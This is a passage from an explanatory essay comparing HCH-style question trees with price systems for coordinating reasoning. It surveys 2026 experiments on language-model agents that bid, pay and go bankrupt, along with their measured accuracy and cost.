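100^*d* × *q*^*d* / 1,000,000 = (100*q*)^*d* / 1,000,000.

If *q* is 5%, three levels give about a one in 8,000 chance of such a message, but ten levels give nearly ten of them. If *q* is half a percent, the number shrinks with every level. The turning point is 1%, which is one divided by the number of assistants, so workers with more help need to be harder to fool. The model is crude because the readers are copies of one person and will all fall for the same argument or all resist it.

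Shah agreed that this could be a major problem, but didn't think real-world evidence showed that it alone makes teams useless.

Markets also select among things that nobody fully understands, but they select by profit. In Alchian's account, a firm survives by covering its costs, so even a persuasive owner eventually runs out of money if the firm is unprofitable. A trader can also profit by betting against a popular mistake, which nobody in a question tree can do. This advantage is limited because traders also get carried away, especially when they can resell what they buy.

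Ordinary mistakes also accumulate, even if they persuade nobody. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, had GPT-3, a 2020 model, solve nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, compared with 15%, 4% and under 2% when it had to answer directly. Splitting up the problem helped a great deal at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as the nesting deepened. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a chain of 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable comes out right only 37% of the time if nobody catches the errors.

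### Prices and questions side by side

The thread compares HCH mostly with bureaucracies, but the argument from markets depends on how HCH compares with a price system.

| | Price system | Question tree |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the split | Many owners and traders, each for their own business | The person at the top, then each worker for the question it receives |
| What participants pass on | Prices, orders and goods | Questions and answers in words |
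| Who judges the result | The buyer, who uses the product | The worker who asked, who reads the answer |
| Feedback from the world | Shortages, unsold stock, profits and losses | None, unless workers can run tests |
| How often it repeats | Continually, for years | Once for each question |
| What participants remember | Accounts, skills, customers and reputations | Only what every copy knows |
| What failure costs | The owner's money and sometimes the firm | Nothing to the worker who failed |

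Workers in a question tree can clearly pass on more information than prices can. A canner can learn from a message that tin has become expensive because of a strike, but can't learn the reason from the price. A market failed to solve the "exactly one bit is 1" puzzle, which a question tree would solve in a few seconds.

Markets have a strong advantage in how people judge results. Somebody who buys a pencil can tell whether it writes without knowing where graphite comes from. Judging a pencil takes far less understanding than making one, which is a large part of why buyers can stay ignorant. The asker in a tree often has no such test, and has to decide from the wording whether to believe an answer she couldn't have produced herself. When the answer is a proof in Lean or a program with good tests, her position is much closer to the pencil buyer's.

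Repetition and memory are useful mainly because of feedback. Goldhaber and Evans cite the study *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. The strategies improved even though each person could tell the next only a limited amount. Trying to pass on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person then experimented less. This small example of success without understanding depends on having a tool that works better or worse when somebody tries it.

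HCH can't learn from repeated attempts, because its definition makes the answer depend only on the question, so asking again gives the same answer. A market that divides work badly at first can recover, because traders revise the division when they lose money. In HCH, the first split has to be good enough, or a worker has to recognise from words alone that it wasn't. The pencil example is therefore weak evidence for HCH as Christiano first defined it. People who want to keep the inference from the pencil to HCH can change HCH to include some of the market's features.

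### Training rounds as repeated trial

HCH is an ideal, and Iterated Distillation and Amplification is the plan for approaching it. Each round of the plan trains the workers for the next tree. One commenter argued that critics forget this, and that it doesn't matter if today's tree fails at important problems as long as the next round does better. After many rounds, the commenter argued, the workers near the top will be far more capable than the people who started the process.

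Training supplies the repetition and memory that HCH lacks, so a model can keep what it learned about splitting questions. But training doesn't by itself give a reason to think each round is better than the last, because the new model learns to reproduce the tree's answers, including the wrong ones. This is like the café owner copying last month's menu without checking the accounts.

Christiano calls a policy C *reachable* from a policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before. By "better" he means that people would be at least as happy with it in any situation they think might come up. The comparison therefore depends on what people would be happy with, which may be the wrong answer when a question is too hard for them.

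Christiano has suggested AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. Its later, self-taught version searches many moves ahead and then trains its quick judgment to match the results of the search. This worked very well. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, so errors in the program's judgment would show up as losses.

Trainers can get something similar by using questions whose answers they know but withhold from the tree. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's *sandwiching* is based on this idea. In sandwiching, people without expertise try to get expert-level results from a knowledgeable model, and experts then score the outcome. Trainers could try many ways of splitting questions and keep those that score well, without anyone knowing why they work. This would be selection of the kind Alchian described. But methods that work on checkable questions may not work on the others,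 which are the ones alignment researchers want the tree to answer.

Even with a reliable score, trainers face the problem of credit assignment. When the final answer in a tree of a million answers is wrong, the score doesn't show which answer caused the error. A firm's losses are a noisy signal of its mistakes, but they at least appear in that firm's accounts.

### A society inside the tree

When Wentworth pictured HCH as a tree of John Wentworths, he imagined most of them politely refusing to take part. He was much more hopeful about a simulated society of copies, who would form small teams that talk face to face, write on forums, offer bounties for solving problems, and trade on who was likely to win them.

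HCH might be able to support this. Christiano described a stronger variant in which a worker can hold a longer conversation with a copy and pass on references to other conversations. Workers could then keep ledgers, ask follow-up questions and build reputations. One commenter agreed that such a tree could in some sense contain a society if each person handled the references without mistakes, but conceded that people can't be relied on to do so.

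Such a society would have some advantages over a real market. Copies with the same goal have no reason to place false orders, so the cheating that worried Reiter and Reichelstein should be rare. Prices could coordinate the copies as the microcovid tax coordinated the housemates.

Somebody still has to decide who has earned a bounty. A proof checker can do that for a theorem, but if the problem is whether a plan for controlling a powerful AI is sound, the copies have to judge each other's arguments, and the money will go to whoever persuades them. In a real market the final buyers use the product. Nobody inside the simulation can use a plan for a world outside it, so prices there would reflect the copies' opinions about the plan.

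The change would also give up much of what attracted alignment researchers to question trees, which was that each step was small enough for a person to check and to demonstrate as training data. A society with its own forums, firms and reputations has no such steps. Supervisors could read every message and still not know where the society was heading, just as nobody can follow an economy by reading invoices. The society's success would be evidence for markets and teams of experts, with the tree only supplying the computation.

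### Adding experiments

Another commenter asked Wentworth about copies who work in a science laboratory and can test a good share of their subquestions. The commenter suspected that HCH is vulnerable to persuasive errors mainly because it rarely checks anything against the world. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments. He didn't think this was strictly necessary, since what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any experiment ever run. But without experiments, the copies would have to spend much of their effort on keeping their reasoning consistent with the real world.

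Of the three changes, requiring workers to predict measurements supplies what HCH most lacks, a check on answers that doesn't depend on how persuasive they are. If a measurement differs from the prediction, everyone above the worker can see it. Writing tests for subproblems does this on a small scale, and Ought lists it among the strategies that seemed to help in the relay.

The relay's players had only limited feedback from outside. Project Euler automatically checks every final answer, but this could have shown the 41 players only that their answer was wrong, not which line was faulty, whereas head office learned much more from the excess demand for tin. On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, Goldhaber and Evans report 13 attempts and an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth, which the website counts as a failure, the same as a wild guess.

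Tests of separate parts can also all succeed while the whole fails. If the two halves of a program each pass their own tests but make different assumptions about the data they exchange, somebody has to run them together to find out. People can test a whole bridge or program on a small scale first, but they can't do this with a plan they get to try only once.

Dai's strongest argument also fails when the work requires experiments. A tree can copy its workers without limit but not the laboratory, and adding workers doesn't make a three-week experiment finish sooner. If a million workers each want the same microscope, some person or mechanism has to decide whose question is worth the time. Each worker knows things about its own subquestion that the others don't, and some experiments are useful only in combination. The workers would be in much the same position as the two workshops that had to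 share 10 tonnes of tin or, in the worse cases, the bidders for A and B.

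## Software agents coordinated by payments, 1985–2026

When a chain of workers produces a wrong answer, somebody has to find out which worker caused it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have tried to solve this problem, called credit assignment, by having programs pay one another. In 2026 several groups tried this with language models, and their experiments give some idea of whether payments can coordinate thinking as they coordinate the making of pencils.

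### How a reward travels backward

In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland described a payment rule called the *bucket brigade*, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. Each program buys the state of a task from the program before it, works on it, and sells the result to the next one (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, 2026). Only the last program gets a reward from outside.

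Suppose three programs, or *agents*, answer a question about a company's profits. A searcher finds the annual report, a reader picks out the figures and a writer gives the answer. Somebody who knows the right answer pays 10 credits for it.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 3 to the operator | 5 from the reader | 2 |
| Reader | 5 to the searcher | 8 from the writer | 3 |
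| Writer | 8 to the reader | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The searcher profits without learning whether the answer was right. If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 8 credits and the other two keep their profits, even if the reader caused the mistake by copying figures from the wrong year. The reader suffers for the mistake only later, once the writer has gone bankrupt and a more careful writer refuses to buy such figures. The rule therefore needs many repetitions and a later agent that can tell good work from bad.

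Agents also have to arrive at sensible bids. According to *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), each agent in Holland's version bids a fixed share of its wealth. Suppose all three agents start with 20 credits and bid a tenth of their wealth. On the first question each bids 2, and only the writer gains, going from 20 credits to 28. On the second, the writer bids 2.80, so the reader gains 0.80. On the third, the reader bids 2.08, so the searcher finally gains 0.08. If every answer is right, all three bids slowly approach 10.

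In the 1990s Eric Baum extended this idea in a program called the Hayek machine. Its agents were simple rules, each specifying an action for a certain kind of situation, and Baum called them an "economy of idiots" in the title of his 1996 paper. He added property rights and let wealth determine which agents survived. He also found that bids that keep adjusting can produce speculative bubbles. An agent might pay 12 credits for a half-finished answer that it can resell for 13, even though the finished answer will earn only 10.

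### What it takes for the best plan to win

Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that such auctions can lead to the best possible overall plan. They used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. An agent has no reason to bid less than the task is worth to it, because its bid doesn't affect the price it pays. Gemp and colleagues explain that the proof also assumes that every agent has an exact copy.

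The copies ensure that enough money reaches the earlier agents in the chain. Suppose the best writer can earn 10 credits from the reader's figures and the next-best writer can earn 6. Without a second copy, the best writer wins and pays 6, so the reader can afford to bid at most 6 for its turn. If another agent can earn 7 credits on average by guessing the answer without any figures, it outbids the reader, and the group earns 7 instead of 10. With two copies of the best writer, both bid 10, so the reader receives 10 and outbids the guesser. The same reasoning applies to the searcher and every earlier agent.

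Chang and colleagues showed that the best plan is an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. Like Arrow and Debreu's theorem, this doesn't show that anyone will find the equilibrium. When two identical agents compete, the winner pays everything the task is worth and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues object that nobody would run an agent on those terms or let a competitor copy it. Their objection doesn't apply to HCH, which consists of copies that share a goal and don't need a profit, though the copies would still have to know what each step is worth.

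Gemp and colleagues then simulated a translation business without competition, with only one agent for each pair of languages. A finished job earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost only 2 cents. The market collapsed. The only agent that could use the Spanish text learned to bid almost nothing for it, because it had no rival. The agent that had produced the Spanish text couldn't recover its cost of 1 cent and went bankrupt. Agents earlier in the chain then lost their buyers too.

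The simulated market recovered when at least two agents with slightly different costs competed for each pair of languages. Two of the four bidding methods worked with two competitors, and all four worked with four competitors. A *managing model* is a language model that splits a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines their results. It wouldn't have needed competing translators, because it could have assigned the job directly to the only Spanish translator.

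Even a competitive market loses some of the reward at each step. Second-price auctions without copies either pass back too little money, as in the example of the two writers, or need a subsidy. Gemp and colleagues therefore prefer auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. To make a profit in such an auction, an agent has to bid less than the task is worth to it. If every agent bids 90% of what it expects to receive, only about 35 cents of a $1 reward is left after ten sales. Long chains therefore need strong competition, so that each agent keeps only a small share.

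Companies are already setting up markets in which AI agents delegate tasks and spend money for their users. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) warn that companies are doing this ad hoc, even though early design choices tend to be hard to change.

### Agents that go bankrupt

*Economy of Minds* combines the bucket brigade with selection. All the agents are the same language model with different instructions, which specify when an agent should offer to act and what it should do. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer acts and pays the agent that acted before it. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money disappear. The system creates new agents by copying a rich agent's instructions with small changes, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, and by rewriting a failed agent's instructions to correct its mistakes, which they call exploration.

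A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so that it gets at least one turn, and never changes its bid. If a step is worth 8 credits and the current winner bids 5, a newcomer can bid 5.50, win and make a profit. Newcomers keep outbidding each other until one bids 8.50, loses money every time it acts and goes bankrupt. The surviving bid ends up close to 8, although no agent has calculated what the step is worth. Alchian described this kind of selection among firms.

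The best-known result is on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qi and colleagues deliberately used weak models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They divided the work among planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to writing a short paragraph or two at a time. Training on 100 problems raised the group's accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%. The same model working alone without these limits scored 51.9%.

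However, 57.0% is the group's best result, and its average is 43.9%, well below the single model's score. The average may include groups that were still learning, because the training curve ends near 57% and Qi and colleagues averaged over the course of training on at least one other task. Even so, comparing the group's best result with the single model's score favours the group, because the single model's score isn't the best of several.

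The experiment on financial research shows more clearly where the gains come from. Qi and colleagues gave each agent only one of four tools, such as a search engine for company filings, and then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
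| Without rewriting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowers the score by 4.5 percentage points on average, which is less than one of the 20 test questions. Removing exploration lowers it by 26.5 points and leaves the group far behind a single agent. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, which supported the work, accurately gives the auction as its example of a part whose removal generally lowered performance, but the auction mattered least of the three. Selection and prices aren't entirely separate in this system, though, because payments determine which agents go bankrupt.

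On one other task, the agents looked for efficient ways to run a neural network on a chip, with lower scores being better. An older specialised method scored 80.2, a single agent 43.1 and the economy 39.3, so most of the improvement came simply from using a newer model. On another, the agents rewrote a program to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud services. The economy reduced the cost to an average of 673, compared with 930 for a single evolving program and 999 for the best of many attempts by a group without selection, so repeated attempts by a group were clearly not enough on their own.

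Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance task, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly but soon fell back to a single copy, while the specialists kept spreading. In a run on scientific questions, by contrast, the group improved partly by dividing the work less. Nine of the 11 successes came from one family of executors, whose instructions grew from four points to eight and came to include checks that had previously needed a separate verifier.

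The final reward always came from outside the economy, from an answer key, a chip simulator or the measured cost of a program. People also chose the starting roles, the tools and the order of the training problems. The order alone changed scores on MATH by about 10 points, and a group that started with the hardest problems ended near 47%. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, begins to apply selection by profit and loss to mathematical proofs, where a proof checker could supply the reward, but its results are preliminary.

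### A market with an assessor

Gemp and colleagues improved the bidding by giving each agent a small neural network that learns what to bid, alongside a language model that never changes. In a task called News Market, the agents answer questions about 1,000 invented corporate scandals. The documents they search are divided into four collections, such as news reports and technical journals, and an agent often needs a name from one document to find the next. Two search agents compete for each collection, one using narrow queries and the other broad ones, and a sales agent writes the final answer.

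They compared this market with a single controller that can search all four collections and alternates between reasoning and searching. They also used HotpotQA, in which each question comes with ten paragraphs, only two of which contain the necessary facts. In the market version, each search agent sees one paragraph. The market below uses the same small model as the first controller, and costs are in US cents per question.

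| Method | News Market accuracy | Cost | HotpotQA accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| One controller, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market, best bidding method | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, standard learning method | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |

In News Market, the auction let small models come close to a larger model's performance at a tenth of the cost. In HotpotQA, the auction only matched a single small model, at about eight times the cost, although no search agent saw more than a tenth of the material.

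The outcome depends heavily on how the agents learn to bid. The standard method, PPO, compares each result with the agent's average past profit. Suppose an agent has been earning 20 cents per win, and stronger competition now forces it to bid more. If it bids more and loses, it earns nothing, and if it wins, it might earn 5 cents. Both results are below its average, so PPO lowers its bids, and the agent starts losing auctions it should win. It works better to adjust bids directly, raising them after a loss and lowering them after a win.

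This market also relies on a central assessor, a language model that reads the goal and all the facts gathered so far before each auction, then scores every agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next. Its instructions state that the sales agent can't contribute until the search agents have found the facts. The agents' networks receive little besides these scores, so they mostly learn how much a score of 8 or 9 is worth. The assessor comes close to having global understanding of the task. It accounts for almost half the market's cost in News Market and about 94% in HotpotQA. Gemp and colleagues list the assessor among their system's limitations.

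The News Market results don't include a direct test of the prices, which would keep the assessor and let the highest-scoring agent act, without bids or payments. The market had also learned from the answer key over many earlier questions, while the controller worked from fixed instructions. Part of the gain may come from choosing between the two kinds of search agent. The search engine gives triple weight to documents that contain an exact name or number from the query, and the auctions came to favour the agents whose narrow queries used these.

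The best evidence that the prices themselves help comes from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Some agents first compete to propose a solution. Any agent that wants to check or revise it must then outbid an agent that submits the current answer. The auction decides when more thinking is worthwhile, a question that came up when Ought's volunteers had time left over. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. Always revising twice reached 71.8%, and a controller that decided whether to revise reached 72.6% with 0.24 revisions. The auction's advantage over the controller is statistically significant, but again only the auction had learned from earlier results.

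### Agents that misjudge their chances

Hayek's canner knows its own costs. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models can predict their own costs and chances of success. It gave six models 93 real software problems and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving the problem in one attempt and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it would have to process. Two models each solved 80.6% of the problems but gave very different forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average estimate of its chance of success was 92.9%, and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. Gemini also predicted that it would use about 1,800 tokens per problem, but it used about 56,000.

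Fradkin and Krishnan turned these forecasts into bids. In their simulation, a model gets the job if its asking price is below a limit drawn at random between zero and $1, and it pays a $2 penalty if it fails. Leaving out the cost of tokens, a model whose chance of success is *p* breaks even at a price of

2(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars.

Both models should bid 48 cents, given their true success rate of 80.6%. Based on their average forecasts, Gemini would bid 15 cents and GPT-5.2 would bid $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6% of the jobs it bid on and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they were equally good at the work.

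An auction would be useful if agents did know which tasks they could solve, as Fradkin and Krishnan show with a simple model. Suppose a cheap agent can solve 60% of tasks and an expensive one 80%, independently of each other. If each bids only on tasks it can solve, the cheap agent takes 60% of all tasks and the expensive one takes 80% of the rest. Together they solve 92%, and nobody pays for a failed attempt.

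But trying the cheap agent first, and the expensive one whenever the cheap one fails, also solves 92%. This costs more than the auction because failed attempts still cost money, but the agents don't need to know anything about themselves. It only requires a reliable test of whether an attempt worked, since without one nobody knows when to try again. Where such a test exists, the auction's advantage is that it saves money.

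Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live version on 50 of the problems. Each of the six models submitted a price and an estimate of its chance of success, and the operator chose a winner using a formula combining the two. The operator paid all the running costs, and software tests determined whether the solution worked. If the first model failed, a different one made a second attempt.

| Arrangement | Problems solved out of 50 |
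|---|---|
| Auction among six models | 29 |
| The same auction, run again | 23 |
| Auction in which models first see their own record | 28 |
| Central model assigns the work | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, two attempts | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

The first auction solved five more problems than GPT-5.2 alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Fradkin and Krishnan ran it again, it solved fewer than either GPT-5.2 or the central model that chose among the same six workers. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which was overconfident and kept winning tasks that suited other models better. They conclude that the original gain came mostly from having different models available rather than from the bidding.

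Better tools made more difference than any way of assigning the work. With them, GPT-5.2 could run tests and revise its solution several times within an attempt, which the other arrangements didn't allow. Newer models may also judge their own chances better than these six did. Fradkin and Krishnan expect that a working market will have to adjust each bid for the bidder's past accuracy, as search engines weigh an advertisement's relevance as well as its price. Someone would have to keep central records of each bidder's accuracy.

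### One model, a manager or an auction

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports Krishnan's later comparison of three arrangements on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the first, one strong model did everything. In the second, a managing model split each task among three workers, criticised the combined result and revised it. In the third, three models bid for each task, and the system judged the answer and could pass a failed task to another model.

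| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Managing model | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The single model did best on coding, where it won two tasks outright and tied for the lead on a third. Krishnan thinks these tasks required keeping the whole design in mind, including the unusual cases. The managing model won a code-cleanup task that split neatly into checking the input, calculating discounts and assembling the result. The auction won only one coding task, and in four of its 15 coding runs no model got the job.

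The auction averaged 7.1 on reasoning, against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the managing model. Much of its lead came from one probability problem that only the auction's models answered correctly. If a right answer scored 10 and a wrong one zero, that problem could account for the whole gap between the auction and the single model. Krishnan attributes the success to independent attempts and retries, since the models were no better than before at judging their own chances.

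The managing model's difficulties support the sceptic about question trees. It had to identify the parts of each task and combine the results, and when it did either wrongly, competent workers couldn't make up for the error. But the auction is not a counterexample, because it didn't split the tasks; one model at a time worked on the whole problem. With only 15 tasks, the overall scores are also too close to show that one arrangement is generally better.

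Removing the managing model can help even without prices. Mirhoseini (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, replaces it with a list of tasks from which agents choose. The agents publish their findings immediately and can correct one another's work. On long software tasks, this system was faster than leading coding agents and also more accurate, by up to 17.5 percentage points over the best of them, partly because its agents spend less time waiting for a manager or repeating one another's work. But the design is nearly the opposite of factored cognition, because every agent can see what all the others have found.

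### Auctions inside a tree

Payments in *Economy of Minds* and in Gemp and colleagues' markets run along a chain. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) combines auctions with a tree. According to Gemp and colleagues, contractors that win a job in this system can auction parts of it to subcontractors. Bidders estimate only their own costs, while a single model estimates the value of the work.

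An undated poster by some of the same researchers, *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions* (Li, Li, Liu and colleagues), presents a similar design. An agent that wins a job decides whether to do all of it or to split it and invite bids for the parts. A language model chooses each job's winner by price and reputation. Agents can also publish a solution and charge others for reusing it, like a patent holder. In simulations, this market succeeded more often than a central planner, and the patents reduced its costs. The poster doesn't include results on real tasks.

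Suppose a contractor wins a $10 job to write a market report. Doing all the work itself would cost $8. Other agents offer to write the section on prices for $3 and the section on competitors for $2, and combining the sections would cost $1. The contractor saves $2 by subcontracting, and it doesn't need to know how the others do their work. Agents at every level of the tree of subcontracts face the same choice Coase described for firms, between doing work internally and buying it.

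The prices show the contractor which parts are cheap to buy, but not whether they are the right parts. If one section covers Europe and the other covers the whole world, each may be correct while the report is useless. A client who notices will refuse to pay, and the contractor loses the $6 it spent. Over many jobs, contractors that split work well get more of it, because the others lose money and reputation, even if nobody can explain what the successful ones do differently. But contractors only learn from their losses if clients can recognise a bad report. In the simulations and experiments so far, somebody outside the market has always been able to check the result.
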